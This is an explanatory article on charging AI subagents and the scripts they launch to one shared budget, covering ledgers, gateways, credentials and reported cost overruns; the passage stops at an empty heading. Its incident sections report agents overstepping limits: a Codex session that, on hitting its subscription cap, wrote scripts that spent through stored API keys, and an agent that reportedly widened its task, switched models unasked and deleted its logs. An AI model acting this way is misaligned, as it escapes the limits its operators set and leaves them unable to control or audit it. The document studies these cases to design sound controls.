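# Charging subagents and the programs they launch to one shared budget

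## Why a limit on one agent does not limit the whole job

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as reading a file or running a command. The program carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again. Many agents can start other agents, called subagents, to do part of their work. Agents can also launch ordinary programs, called tool processes, such as a test runner or a script the agent has just written. The first agent of a job and all the subagents and tool processes that descend from it make up an agent tree. A budget limits how much of each resource the tree may use. The resources are tokens (the short pieces of text in which providers measure model use), money, time, memory and calls.

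Most software for running agents lets users limit each agent separately. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the `maxTurns` setting stops a subagent after a set number of turns, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*. The setting does not add up turns across subagents. In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan (2026) compared eight widely used agent frameworks and found that all of them had iteration limits and timeouts, but none had a rule to keep the budgets of delegated agents within the budget of the agent that delegated the work.

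A limit on each agent does not limit the whole job. Suppose a company wants to replace an outdated date library in a program of 400 files, and caps every agent at 100,000 tokens. The main agent starts three subagents. To check the files for time-zone errors quickly, one of them writes a script that sends each file to a language model with a short question. The script reads the company's access key from the machine's settings and makes 400 requests of 2,500 tokens each.

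| Part of the tree | Work | Tokens | Own cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Plans, delegates, merges results | 90,000 | 100,000 |
| Subagent 1 | Lists the uses of the old library | 60,000 | 100,000 |
| Subagent 2 | Edits files, runs the tests | 95,000 | 100,000 |
| Subagent 3 | Writes and launches the script | 35,000 | 100,000 |
| Script | Sends 400 files to a model | 1,000,000 | none |
| Whole tree | | 1,280,000 | none |

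Every agent stays within its cap, but the whole job uses almost thirteen times the cap for one agent. Subagent 3 has the lowest token count of the four agents because its count leaves out a script it launched, which used 78% of the job's tokens. The script sends single requests and never chooses an action, so it is not an agent and a limit on agents does not apply to it. The test runner uses no tokens, but it takes processor time and memory, which only the operating system can count reliably.

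### The arithmetic of a per-agent cap

Even without such scripts, the total grows quickly. Let L be the cap on each agent, b the fan-out (how many children each agent may have) and d the depth (how many generations of subagents may follow the main agent). The main agent can have b children, these can have b² children between them, and so on down to the last generation. The tree may therefore use

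L(1 + b + b² + … + b^d) = L(b^(d+1) − 1)/(b − 1), for b greater than 1.

If each agent may use L = 100,000 tokens and launch b = 4 subagents, and there are d = 3 generations of subagents, the job can have 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 agents and use 8.5 million tokens. About three quarters of the agents are in the last generation. One more generation raises the totals to 341 agents and 34.1 million tokens.

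Lowering the cap on each agent does not fix this. Holding the full tree of 85 agents to 100,000 tokens would leave each agent 1,176, which is too little to read one long source file. Most jobs never grow to the full tree, so a cap that low would severely restrict them for no benefit. But if the cap is high enough for a typical job, a full tree can still use 85 times that amount.

In the formula, b is also the number of children an agent may start over its whole life. In practice, the per-agent cap often limits only how many children run at the same time. An agent can then start a new child whenever one finishes, so the formula no longer bounds the job's total.

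*Subagents in the SDK*, Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on Claude Code, says that the model decides on its own when to start subagents and how many, and that one prompt can grow into a tree of agents. The shape of the tree is therefore not known when the job begins. Developers can instruct the model to delegate less, but Anthropic advises them to set enforced limits as well, because instructions influence what the model does without guaranteeing it.

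### Tokens, bills and three kinds of limit

Providers charge separately for input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes. *Anthropic API pricing in 2026* (2026), a summary of September list prices by the software vendor eesel AI, puts Claude Fable 5.1 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 at $1 and $5. Output often includes reasoning that the provider bills for but does not show.

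An agent processes far more input tokens than its conversation contains. The model keeps nothing between requests, so the program around it normally sends the whole conversation again at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the ninth request contains 18,000, and the nine requests together contain 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 9) = 90,000 input tokens. Providers reduce the cost by caching the repeated text and charging less to read it again. On Fable 5.1, reading cached text costs $0.25 per million tokens, a fortieth of the ordinary input price. Writing text to the cache costs more than ordinary input, according to Anthropic's *Track cost and usage*.

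The number of tokens therefore does not determine the cost. On Fable 5.1, the 85-agent tree's 8.5 million tokens would cost $85 if all were fresh input, $425 if all were output, and about $2 if all came from the cache.

Only a limit on total use caps how much a job can use, however slowly it runs. It is easy to confuse with a rate limit, which restricts how much a customer may use per minute, and a concurrency limit, which restricts how many agents or requests may run at once.

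Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists both per-minute limits and monthly spend caps. The lowest standard limits for the Fable 5 models are 500,000 uncached input tokens and 100,000 output tokens a minute. A job running at exactly that rate would cost $5 for input and $5 for output every minute, or $600 an hour, and the rate limit would never stop it. The monthly spend cap, which is $500 for customers on the lowest standard tier, would stop it after 50 minutes. Anthropic then suspends the organisation's use until the first day of the next month, unless the customer obtains a higher limit, so one runaway job can halt everyone else's work.

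Limiting how many subagents run at once also doesn't limit the whole job. Claude Code can run a dynamic workflow, a script that the model writes to start many subagents. By default, the software runs up to 16 of these at once and allows 1,000 in a run, according to Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*. If each subagent can use 100,000 tokens, 16 of them could use 1.6 million, while the whole run could use 100 million. Anthropic says the limit of 16 protects the machine on which the agents run, and the limit of 1,000 prevents runaway loops.

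### Who wants an account for the whole tree

The operator, who deploys the agents and pays the provider, has the most obvious interest in limiting their use. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning their budgets and notes that the operator bears the loss, not the makers of the framework. Operators also want predictable costs. Ye and Tan ran a pair of agents, one writing code and one reviewing it, on 70 programming problems, with and without limits. The limits cut average use from 34,606 tokens to 3,461 and reduced the variance by a factor of 525. The share of problems solved fell from 60.0% to 52.9%, a difference too small for the experiment to distinguish from chance. The token cap was 50,000, far above the limited agents' average use, so most of the reduction probably came from the other two changes, which were a lower limit on rounds of revision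 and prompts that included the remaining budget.

An account also helps to find waste that stays within the budget. Garg (2026), in *The Orchestrator's Tax*, describes a real coding session with a main agent and four subagents. Two of the subagents worked in the same area of the code, and each had to learn its structure and testing conventions from scratch. Two simple progress checks each copied tens of thousands of tokens of a subagent's transcript into the main agent's conversation. The main agent judged that the checks used more tokens than the duplicated work, but Garg could not confirm this without a token count for each call.

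Providers share machines among customers, and Anthropic says one purpose of its limits is fair distribution among users. Providers already record each customer's usage, including usage by subagents and scripts, because every request carries a customer's key. That record is too coarse to control one job, since it combines all of an organisation's jobs and omits anything the job's agents and programs buy from another company. Flat-fee subscriptions give providers another reason to track usage. The news site Forkast quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who used $110.42 worth of tokens in one day on a $100-a-month subscription.

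Other people want the cap for safety. A limit on steps, search or computing effort can restrain how many passwords an agent tries, how long it looks for a flaw in a program, or how many changes it makes before a person checks them. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, give the example of an agent that repairs a failing service and may make at most 20 changes to the live system. If that agent starts three subagents and each receives a copy of the limit, the four agents together may make 80 changes. An evaluator who tests what a model can achieve in 50 steps has the same problem if the model can hand work to subagents whose steps don't count toward the 50.

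Risk accumulates over a tree in much the same way. If each of 85 agents independently has a 1% chance of causing some serious harm, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^85, or 57%, even though each agent would pass a test that allowed 1%. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) draws on an earlier scheme, Progressive Risk Vesting, which keeps one risk budget for the whole job and charges it whenever a branch is about to do something irreversible. The scheme depends on an estimate of the risk of each such action, which is much harder to obtain than a count of tokens. A cap on effort is also limited as a safety measure, because it restrains persistence and search but does not stop an agent from deleting a database with one command that takes little effort.

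### Three properties of a sound account

A tree-wide account keeps one ledger for the job that records what the tree has received, set aside, spent and returned. Its limit holds only if all spending is charged to some root, children cannot create budget, and spending stops before the limit.

The script in the coding job breaks the rule that all spending goes to some root, because its million tokens appear in no agent's ledger. Ordinary reporting can break it too. In Anthropic's developer kit, the `usage` field leaves out everything that subagents consume, while `total_cost_usd` includes it, so an operator who adds up `usage` will undercount as soon as the agent delegates. Even `total_cost_usd` is an estimate that the software makes on the user's machine, and it would not include spending by a script that contacts a model directly with its own key.

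A safer design does not rely on agents to report whose work they are doing. In the system that *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) describes, the harness (the program that runs the agents and carries out their actions) gives each new worker its identity, and the worker's ledger entry exists before the worker does. If an agent starts more workers than the harness has provided for, there are no identities left for the extra workers, so they cannot draw on the job's task budget. This would not by itself protect a token budget if a worker without an identity could still call a model. In *L3M* (2026), another harness, the root of every tree is a grant from a human, which no agent can alter.

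To prevent children from creating budget, *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) requires that each agent's own spending plus the budgets it gives its children be no larger than its own budget. This rule also limits the whole tree. An agent without children spends at most its budget. If every child's branch stays within that child's budget, the parent's branch stays within the parent's budget, and the same reasoning applies to each generation up to the root. With a root budget of 100,000 tokens, a tree of 85 agents can therefore use at most 100,000 tokens in total, whereas a separate 100,000-token limit for each agent would allow 8.5 million.

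The proof assumes that the software enforces the rule in every case, so a small error can break the guarantee. *Concordat* (2026), a programming library for agents, subtracts a child's allowance from its parent's budget. An early version accepted negative allowances, so a parent with 100,000 tokens that gave a child −50,000 would have ended up with 150,000. The next version fixed this and also prevents a child from having an unlimited allowance of any resource that is limited for its parent.

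Copying a budget is a subtler way to increase it. Two subagents can safely hold the same permission to read a folder, but if each has a record showing that 10,000 tokens remain, together they may spend 20,000. Zhu and Wang write that the remaining budget of a delegated job "is no longer a local counter".

Stopping an agent before its limit is difficult because its software can measure a model call's usage only after the call ends. Ye and Tan's monitor checks the total between actions. In one trial, it stopped an agent with a 40,000-token budget after the agent had used 56,000 tokens, 40% over budget. Anthropic likewise tells developers in its documentation to expect a final cost "at or above" the spending cap when a job reaches it. When several agents have calls in progress, each can add to the overshoot.

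The alternative is to reserve the most a call could cost before making it, and to refuse the call if that amount no longer fits in the budget. After the call, the software records the measured cost and returns the rest. This guarantees that spending stays within the budget only if no call costs more than the amount reserved for it. Khan, whose budgeting library works this way, excludes reasoning models from the guarantee because providers bill for hidden reasoning that the request's output limit does not cap.

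## How overruns have happened in practice

Much of the evidence on how agents overspend comes from public reports. Khan gathered 110 of them from GitHub, where many open-source projects host their code and discuss bugs. The reports cover 21 projects and date from 2023 to April 2026.

Khan counts 63 of the reports as confirmed incidents, in which a user described a cost overrun with symptoms that others could reproduce, and the other 47 as supporting evidence. In 28 of those 47, a maintainer (a developer who looks after the project) acknowledged that a budget limit was missing or broken. Another 14 are requests for such a limit, and 5 combine a request with a partial report of an overrun. Few reports give a sum of money, and most of the sums are small. The largest is about $2,150, which one user of the search tool Danswer lost within a few days.

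### How Khan found and sorted the reports

Khan started from agent projects that at least 1,000 GitHub users had bookmarked by January 2026, and kept those that had a setting for a budget, cost or token limit, or a report whose title mentioned a cost overrun or runaway spending. Khan then searched the projects' reports for terms such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop". A report qualified if it gave a loss in dollars or a multiplied token count, described a specific mechanism, or contained a maintainer's acknowledgement of the problem. Of 167 candidates, 110 qualified.

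Khan's catalogue can show that these failures recur in separately developed software. It can't show how often they happen, because Khan chose projects partly for having such failures and nobody knows how many jobs ran without trouble. Projects with more users tend to produce more reports, which may be why LangChain and its related packages account for 33 of the 110 entries. Closed products such as the code editor Cursor are missing. Entries rose from 25 in 2024 to 52 in 2025, but Khan does not treat this as a sign that overruns are becoming more common, because the use of agents also grew.

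Khan found no case in which someone stopped an overrun before a user had paid for it. Khan's method made that result almost inevitable, because people rarely report a loss that did not happen.

Khan tested whether the search terms had created the pattern by choosing 20 other projects by popularity alone and reading 186 of their 3,461 reports. Twelve of the 20 projects had at least one report that qualified. This suggests that the problem extends beyond projects picked for having it, but the evidence is weak because one person did all the sorting and often read only the title and first comment. The result also counts projects with a report, so the share of jobs that overrun could still be tiny.

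A second person, who had not seen the original labels, sorted the catalogue's reports independently. The two raters used four labels: fixed bug, unfixed bug, maintainer's statement and feature request. They agreed in 101 of 113 comparisons, or 89.4%. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for luck. Two people who assigned these labels at random, in the same proportions, would agree about 35% of the time, so kappa is

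(0.894 − 0.35)/(1 − 0.35) = 0.837,

where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The result supports the four labels, but it does not directly support the count of 63. Khan grouped the entries into confirmed incidents, gaps and requests separately, and the labels do not determine that grouping. The raters agreed least about feature requests, because a user who asks how to control spending may be reporting a fault or asking for something new.

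### The eight mechanisms

Khan also sorted the entries by what drove the cost.

| Mechanism | Entries | Frameworks | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 | 12 | An agent repeats a step with no limit on the total cost |
| Poor cost visibility | 22 | 9 | Software reports wrong or missing token counts and costs |
| Growing context | 13 | 7 | Requests carry more and more text |
| Storage | 13 | 5 | Stored data adds to the cost |
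| Missing budget feature | 12 | 6 | Software has no working limit on total spending |
| Delegation fan-out | 11 | 6 | Several agents spend at the same time |
| Dropped provider options | 6 | 3 | Software silently ignores a setting meant for the provider |
| Images and other media | 6 | 2 | A file enters the request in a form that uses many tokens |

These counts are rough. When a second rater assigned the mechanisms, kappa was 0.44, and the two raters agreed well only on poor cost visibility and media. Khan writes elsewhere in the paper that nobody checked the mechanisms independently, so even the 0.44 is uncertain. Many reports also fit more than one category. In one, the software ignored a user's setting to turn off retries after a timeout, so the case counts as both a retry loop and a dropped option.

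A fault in Claude Code shows how a loop can use up money without doing any work. When a conversation nears the limit of what the model can read at once, the software replaces it with a summary. In 2025, some users found that summarising left so little free space that the software soon had to do it again, repeatedly. One user spent $235 in four days. Anthropic fixed that user's case two days after it was reported.

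Agents can also loop when nothing has gone wrong. Relux Works' *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day* describes the goal mode of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which starts a new turn 0.03 seconds after the last one ends. An agent waiting for a slow program therefore keeps checking on it, and rereads its whole conversation each time. In a conversation of 300,000 tokens, 100 checks use 30 million tokens. Of 3,808 sessions in the company's archive, the 52 that used goal mode consumed half of all input tokens. They averaged about 72 times as many input tokens as ordinary sessions, so an operator who set budgets from the overall average would badly misjudge both kinds.

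An inaccurate token count can make a budget limit ineffective. One user found that LangChain's counter returned 815 tokens for a request that a second method put at about 13,000. A budget based on that counter would have let the agent use about 16 times its limit. Software that monitors an agent can also use many tokens itself. In the Mastra framework, a component that uses a model to track the agent's work consumed up to 2 million tokens in a single call.

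As early as April 2023, a user of AutoGPT, one of the first popular agents, asked for a budget for each session with a soft and a hard cap. Khan argues that a hard cap would limit the loss from all eight mechanisms because it applies whatever the cause of the spending. This is true only if the software counts spending correctly, which it failed to do in the 22 entries on poor cost visibility.

### Overruns through delegation

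The typical fan-out failure Khan describes is a race between subagents that draw on one shared pool. For example, the pool might have 20,000 tokens left when three subagents are each about to make a call that will use 15,000.

1. The first subagent's software checks the pool, finds 20,000 tokens and sends the request.
2. While that request is running, the software checks the pool for the other two. It still finds 20,000 tokens each time, because nothing has been charged yet, and sends both requests.
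3. The three calls finish and the software charges 45,000 tokens to a pool that held 20,000.

The subagents overshot the budget by 25,000 tokens, although the software checked the balance before every call. If they had run one after another, only 5,000 tokens would have remained at the second check, and the software would have refused the call. A developer who tests the software with one agent will therefore never see the fault. Khan reproduced the race in an experiment and removed it by combining the check and the charge into a single step that no other subagent can interrupt.

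Khan says all 11 fan-out entries involve this race, but some of them describe other faults. In one, a session of the agent OpenClaw made 123 calls to Anthropic's Opus model in 16 minutes and cost $4.85, a rate of about $437 a day. The race could not have occurred there because there was no cap to check against, and the developers declined to add one.

In another report, Codex's limit on open subagents stopped useful work. A user started 24 subagents over nine rounds of conversation and closed 14 of them. The others still counted toward the limit, which applied regardless of how much the job had spent, and from the fourth round on Codex would not start new ones. A maintainer closed the report, explaining that the software was working as designed.

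Delegation also multiplies the tokens used by a long conversation. In *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, a Codex user complained that each new subagent received a copy of everything its parent had read and written. If a parent with a conversation of 200,000 tokens starts four subagents this way, their first requests alone contain 800,000 input tokens. The user's remedy included a limit of two subagents at a time, which doesn't cap the job's total token use.

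A few subagents can use a large number of tokens if they run long enough. The operator rulestack reports in *One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens* that a single prompt kept an agent tree running for 23 hours. Twenty-two long-lived subagents used 2.34 billion of the 3.57 billion tokens, an average of 106 million each. At the Fable 5.1 prices given earlier, 3.57 billion input tokens would cost about $890 if all came from the cache and about $35,700 if none did. A limit of 25 subagents would have allowed the whole run, but a token budget for the tree would have stopped it at the limit the operator set.

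### An agent that repeated a failing task 15,000 times

The simplest kind of overrun involves no subagents. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells a case from a report by Google Cloud and its security company Mandiant, as covered by the news site Help Net Security. An unnamed financial company had an agent that corrected irregularities in its ledger. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to fix the record and made more than 15,000 paid calls in less than an hour, costing about $50,000.

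These figures work out to about $3.33 a call and more than four calls a second. At $10 per million tokens, $3.33 buys 333,000 input tokens, and a model would normally need much longer than a quarter of a second to process them. The agent therefore probably made many calls at once, or paid for services other than a language model. If it paid for other services, a budget that counted only tokens would have missed some or all of the cost.

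Churchill mentions no spending limit on the agent, and argues that the software should have checked a cap before each paid call. Either a tree-wide budget checked this way or a limit on the one agent would have contained the spending. A $500 budget would have stopped the job after about 150 calls, or 36 seconds at the average rate. The budget would not have reliably prevented the other damage, because the agent could write directly to the company's billing databases. It disrupted live transactions before anyone stopped it.

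### A reported bill of $78,000 for 826 child tasks

*OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026) describes a much larger case. It reports that a user asked Codex on July 10, 2026 to check a product's interface, and that the agent created 826 child tasks, moved to a more capable model without asking, and extended the work to servers, security audits and release preparation. The estimated cost was $78,000. If these details are right, this would be the clearest example of a runaway agent tree.

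The story has not been traced to its original source. Cross does not identify the user or the user's original report, and the OpenAI statements in the article concern other incidents. Cross gives only an estimate of the cost, with no invoice to confirm it, and reports that the agent deleted most of its own logs.

The figures are also hard to reconcile. Local counters recorded 147.9 billion tokens for 104 of the tasks. Even if those tasks accounted for the full $78,000 and the other 722 cost nothing, the average price would be 53 cents per million tokens, compared with the $10 that Fable 5.1 costs for fresh input. Either the provider charged a low cached rate for most of the text, or the local totals included the same text more than once.

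Cross reports that the user had no spending cap or alert and that Codex had no limit on depth or number of steps. If the estimate is right, the average child task cost $94. A $100 cap on each agent might therefore have stopped only the more expensive tasks, while a $100 budget for the whole tree would have ended the job almost at once if every child task drew on it.

### A script that kept spending after its agent had stopped

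The best-documented incident involved far less money but shows a problem that the other two do not. A developer who posts as dev112 described it in *My codex session hit its subscription limit* (2026), with figures from the provider's billing records and extracts from the agent's transcript. The developer had split a large image and video analysis job among ten Codex sessions on a flat-fee subscription and told each to continue until it finished its share.

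One session reached the subscription's usage limit. It had also written scripts that sent the remaining work straight to OpenAI's API, which charges by the token. The scripts took the API key from a settings file in the agent's working folder. The developer had forbidden the agent to use the ChatGPT website, but had not thought to forbid the API.

On July 19, the scripts made 1,917 requests and used 62.2 million tokens, which cost about $453. They could also send work to Google's Gemini models, and the Gemini key in the same file incurred charges during the same hours. The developer could not tell how many of those charges came from the scripts, because the company's live application used the same key.

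The subscription limit stopped the session but had no effect on programs billed to a different account. The developer had also set a $600 monthly spend limit for the organisation at OpenAI, with alerts at 80% and 100%, and a $600 monthly cap on automatic card payments. Spending that month still reached $812.47. The developer does not know why, and now treats such limits as warnings rather than relying on them to stop spending.

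Even a strict monthly limit would have been a poor substitute for a budget on the job. If OpenAI had stopped all use at $600, the organisation would have saved about $212, but its live application would have lost access for the rest of the month. A monthly cap can stop some runaway jobs if the provider checks it during the month, although Microsoft argues that a monthly cap on a key or a team cannot stop them because it acts on a total known only after the job has finished.

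A shared budget would have stopped the scripts only if their requests had been charged to it. Codex's request log contained none of the 1,917 requests, and OpenAI's support staff confirmed that the company bills such requests separately from the subscription.

A person had also started the ten sessions separately, with no parent session above them, so the operator would have had to open one account for the job and attach each session to it. Because the scripts could switch providers, a limit at OpenAI alone would not have capped the total. The developer concluded that control has to apply to the keys themselves, either by setting a budget on each key at the provider or by storing the keys where the agent cannot read them.

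## Choosing what to count and where to measure it

A budget on each API key, which dev112 recommended, covers only what one provider bills to that key. It leaves out spending at a second provider, the memory a test runner uses, and the number of changes an agent makes to a live system. An operator therefore has to choose which resources to count, then measure each one at a point that agents and their programs cannot bypass.

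### Resources that a tree uses up or occupies

Input, visible output and hidden reasoning tokens need separate counts. OpenAI reports the number of reasoning tokens with each response, which can range from a few hundred to tens of thousands. Khan excludes all reasoning models from the guarantee, which seems too broad for OpenAI's current API, because the `max_output_tokens` setting on a request limits reasoning and visible output together. If the limit is too low, the model may reach it while still reasoning, and the customer then pays for a response with no answer. OpenAI suggests that developers allow at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when they start using these models.

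Token limits also differ in how they treat cached text. Docker Agent, a program for running agents, counts fresh input, cache writes, cache reads and output toward its token limit, according to Docker's *Budget*. Anthropic leaves cache reads out of its limits on input tokens per minute. A token limit therefore means little without a list of the kinds of tokens it includes.

A single dollar limit can cover several kinds of usage. Anthropic's *Session budgets* describes one for agents that run on the company's own servers. The limit covers tokens at list price, web searches at $10 per 1,000 and running time at $0.08 an hour. A session that used $2 of tokens, made 50 searches and ran for three hours would count as $2 + $0.50 + $0.24 = $2.74. Fetching a web page carries no charge of its own, so a dollar limit barely restricts how many pages an agent downloads. Separate counts of model calls and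 tool calls help with actions like this, which cost little but still need a limit. Both counts are needed because one tool call can launch a script that makes 400 model calls.

Time can also be measured in several ways. Suppose three subagents work side by side for ten minutes, and the user then takes an hour to reply. The elapsed time is 70 minutes, which is the measure an operator with a deadline needs. Docker adds up only the time that agents spend on their turns, so a budget does not run out while the user is reading. This gives 30 minutes. Anthropic counts overlapping work in a session once, which gives 10 minutes. Processor time is another measure. A test runner that keeps four processor cores busy for ten minutes uses 40 minutes of it, while a program waiting for a model's reply uses almost none.

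The tree uses up tokens, money, calls and time, and stopping an agent does not bring them back. Memory is different because programs release it after use. If two test runs each need 4 GB and run one after the other, the tree never holds more than 4 GB, but a ledger that added the two amounts would record 8 GB and might needlessly refuse the second run. The ledger should therefore compare current memory use with the memory limit, and the total tokens used so far with the token limit. The same distinction applies to limits on agents, which can cap the number running at once or the number ever started.

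### Why the budget is a vector

Ye and Tan represent a budget as a vector, which is a list with a separate limit for each resource. Their example includes 100,000 tokens, 50 API calls, 10 iterations and $5 of outside costs. If b_i is the limit on resource i and c_i(t) is the amount used by time t, the job must satisfy

c_i(t) ≤ b_i for every i.

The run ends when any one resource reaches its limit. Ye and Tan summarise the state of a job by its most heavily used resource. If a job has used 64% of its tokens, 40% of its money and 95% of its memory, this figure is 95%. A combined score such as the average would be only 66%, even though the next program the job launches may run out of memory. Ye and Tan treat all use as cumulative, so their figure can never fall. Memory can be freed, so to include it, c_i(t) has to mean the amount that the tree holds at time t.

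They also subtract input tokens from the token budget to find how much remains for reasoning and output, on the grounds that the task largely determines the input. This works better for a single request than for an agent, whose total input depends as much on the number of steps as on the task.

### Five places to measure

The code that runs an agent's loop receives the token count for each reply and can immediately block the next request. It counts only the tokens in its own conversation, so it misses requests from subagents and scripts.

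Token counts can be wrong even for a single conversation. In Anthropic's developer kit, several messages from one response may carry the same usage figures, so a program that adds them counts the same tokens repeatedly. The output figure on each message is a placeholder from before the model wrote its answer, and the real figure comes at the end. Khan notes that if a client cancels a response while it is arriving, the provider may never send the final usage report.

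The runtime, or harness, starts every subagent, so it can keep one total for all of them. Docker Agent has one budget for the whole run, which covers every subagent and the model calls that summarise long conversations. With a budget of $0.50, ten subagents share $0.50 in total. Docker Agent checks the budget between turns and does not interrupt a model call or tool that is already running.

Docker's total has gaps. A model with no known price adds nothing to the money count, although the software warns the user. Agents that run in an external harness are not charged to the budget, and a script with its own provider key would not be either. Restarting the software also resets its counters. In Anthropic's developer kit, `modelUsage` counts tokens for the whole tree, but the `maxBudgetUsd` limit does not include what a resumed session spent earlier, and it starts again when the application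 clears the conversation. Some runtimes do not readily provide a total. The company behind the code editor Cursor says in a forum thread, *In SDK, sub agent token calculation*, that its developer kit does not yet attribute subagents' usage directly. Users can add up usage records afterwards, but Cursor groups those records by the hour, which is too slow to stop a job.

**At a gateway.** A gateway is a server that forwards requests to models or paid services. It can count requests from scripts as easily as those from agents, across several providers, and can refuse a request before the provider charges for it. To tell whether a request fits the budget, it must estimate the cost in advance. It cannot count processor time or memory used on the agents' machine, and any program that has another key and can reach a provider directly can bypass it.

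A gateway's settings also affect whether its limit holds. According to its maker's *Budgets, Rate Limits*, the open-source gateway LiteLLM compares each budget with spending recorded in a database. Without a database, it lets requests through even if the operator has set a global budget. In another gateway, described in agentgateway's *Budget and spend limits*, each user or key has a balance that refills at set intervals. A job that lasts through two refills can spend three full balances, so this limits the rate of spending rather than the job's total.

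The model provider can count every request made with its keys, including those that bypass the runtime and the gateway. It cannot stop an agent that holds another provider's key, or count what the agents and their programs use on the operator's machine.

Anthropic's usage and cost reports are useful for checking a ledger, but they arrive too late to stop spending. When a session has a budget, Anthropic checks its spending before each request and can refuse that request. An operator who builds a limit from usage reports has to wait for the data, which typically appears within five minutes of a request's completion, according to Anthropic's *Usage and Cost API*. A job that spends $600 an hour would spend another $50 in that time. Costs in dollars come only as daily totals, which include the charge for running code on Anthropic's servers. The faster usage figures omit that charge. For its enterprise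 plans, Anthropic refreshes the analytics every four hours and may revise them for up to 30 days.

The kernel, the core of the operating system, can count the processor time and memory a program uses, whatever language an agent wrote it in. It can also refuse a request for more memory immediately. It can't count tokens, because a model request looks like any other encrypted network traffic. It also doesn't charge the job for work that a program hands to another machine or to a background service outside the job's cgroup.

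### Connecting every charge to its job

Measurements from several places can be combined into one account only if each is labeled with the job that caused it. The operator can label them with a root identifier, a unique name for the job's whole tree of subagents and programs.

1. Before the first agent starts, the harness creates an identifier, such as `job-7f3a`, and opens a ledger entry with the job's budget.
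2. The harness obtains a credential for the job from the gateway, which records that anything using the credential belongs to `job-7f3a`. Only the gateway holds the providers' real keys.
3. When an agent asks for a subagent, the harness creates the child's identifier and records its parent and root. The agent does not supply any of these.
4. When an agent launches a program, the harness puts the program in a cgroup that belongs to `job-7f3a`. If the program needs a model, it receives a credential that charges the same job.
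5. For each request, the gateway uses the credential to find the job and checks its ledger. It refuses a request that has no valid credential.

In the date-library job, the script's 400 requests would then appear under `job-7f3a`. Suppose the job had a budget of 500,000 tokens and the four agents had already used their 280,000. The remaining 220,000 would cover 88 of the script's requests, and the gateway would reject the 89th.

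### Why a label from the agent is weaker than a credential

The gateway could instead require each caller to identify the job it is working for. LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets* describes a setting of this sort, which lets an operator require a trace ID on every call made with an agent's key. The trace ID groups calls into a session, and LiteLLM rejects calls without one. The dollar limit for a session depends on this ID.

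Rejecting calls without a label catches a script that omits one, but it does not verify that a label is correct. If the limit is $5 a session and a script generates a new trace ID for each of its 400 requests, the gateway would treat them as 400 sessions and allow up to $2,000 in total, unless a limit on the key stopped the script sooner. This can happen by accident if the script uses a library that starts a new trace for every request.

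A label tied to a credential does not depend on what the caller writes. LiteLLM's *Setting Tag Budgets* describes two ways to tag requests. A caller can send a tag with each request, or the operator can attach a tag to a key, and every request made with that key inherits the tag and its budget. An agent that holds only this key cannot avoid the tag by omitting it.

Some systems combine the two, and then the weaker one may determine whose budget is charged. LiteLLM describes one arrangement in which a credential identifies the agent making a call, but the agent copies the user's name from the incoming request into a field on the outgoing one, and that field determines which user's budget applies. A faulty or manipulated agent could therefore charge the wrong user, even though the gateway could identify the agent from its credential.

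A provider's keys can have the same weakness. Anthropic lets an organisation divide its use among workspaces, each with its own keys and limits. According to Anthropic's *Workspaces*, some keys always charge one workspace, while others charge whichever workspace the request names, if the key's owner has access to it. An agent with the second kind of key can choose which workspace to charge. Anthropic includes the workspace's identifier in its response, so the harness can at least check which workspace was charged.

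Tying the label to a credential works only if agents cannot obtain other credentials. In dev112's case, the scripts used a Gemini key that belonged to the company's live application, so even a correct label would have charged their usage to the application instead of the job.

### The limits that OpenAI and Anthropic offer

According to OpenAI's *Spend limits*, when monthly spending reaches the amount set for an alert, OpenAI sends a notification and continues to serve requests. A hard limit makes requests fail, and an operator can set one for the whole organisation or for a single project. To enforce an organisation's limit, the operator must turn on a separate setting as well as enter a monthly amount. An unenforced limit could explain why dev112 spent more than $600.

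Spending can slightly exceed even a hard limit, because OpenAI needs time to apply the limit across its systems. OpenAI's *Rate limits and spend with Terraform* shows how to set a project's rate limits and spend alerts in configuration files, and warns that the alerts do not enforce a cap.

Anthropic caps an organisation's monthly spending at $500, rising to $1,000 and $200,000 on the two higher standard tiers. Organisations with custom terms have no such cap. A customer can set a lower limit for the organisation and separate limits for its workspaces. The organisation's limit always applies, even if the workspace limits add up to more.

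The two kinds of limit produce different errors, which matters for agents that retry failed requests. At a limit that the customer set, Anthropic normally returns code 400. At the tier's monthly cap, it returns code 429, the same code it uses when a customer sends requests too quickly. Waiting a few seconds fixes a rate limit, but a request refused at the monthly cap will keep failing until access resumes. Software should therefore read the more specific error code in the response before it retries.

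Every organisation also has a default workspace, whose spending limit may not count some usage, including agent sessions on Anthropic's servers and some use of Claude Code by people who sign in with a Console account. The organisation's limit does count this usage.

Anthropic's session budgets come closer to a budget for an agent tree. All the agents in a session share one budget, and once the session reaches the limit, each agent pauses before its next model request, but requests already in progress still finish. In *Budgets*, Avilla (2026) ran a research agent with a 10-cent limit, and it stopped at 12 cents. Ten agents with 50-cent requests in progress could overshoot by up to $5. Anthropic refuses to create a session with a budget if the session includes a model with no public price, which is safer than counting that model's use as zero.

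The shared budget covers only one session. An operator can set a budget on a deployment, a saved configuration that starts sessions automatically, but Anthropic copies that budget to each session. If a deployment with a $20 budget starts 30 sessions, those sessions can spend $600 in total.

### Two jobs under one account

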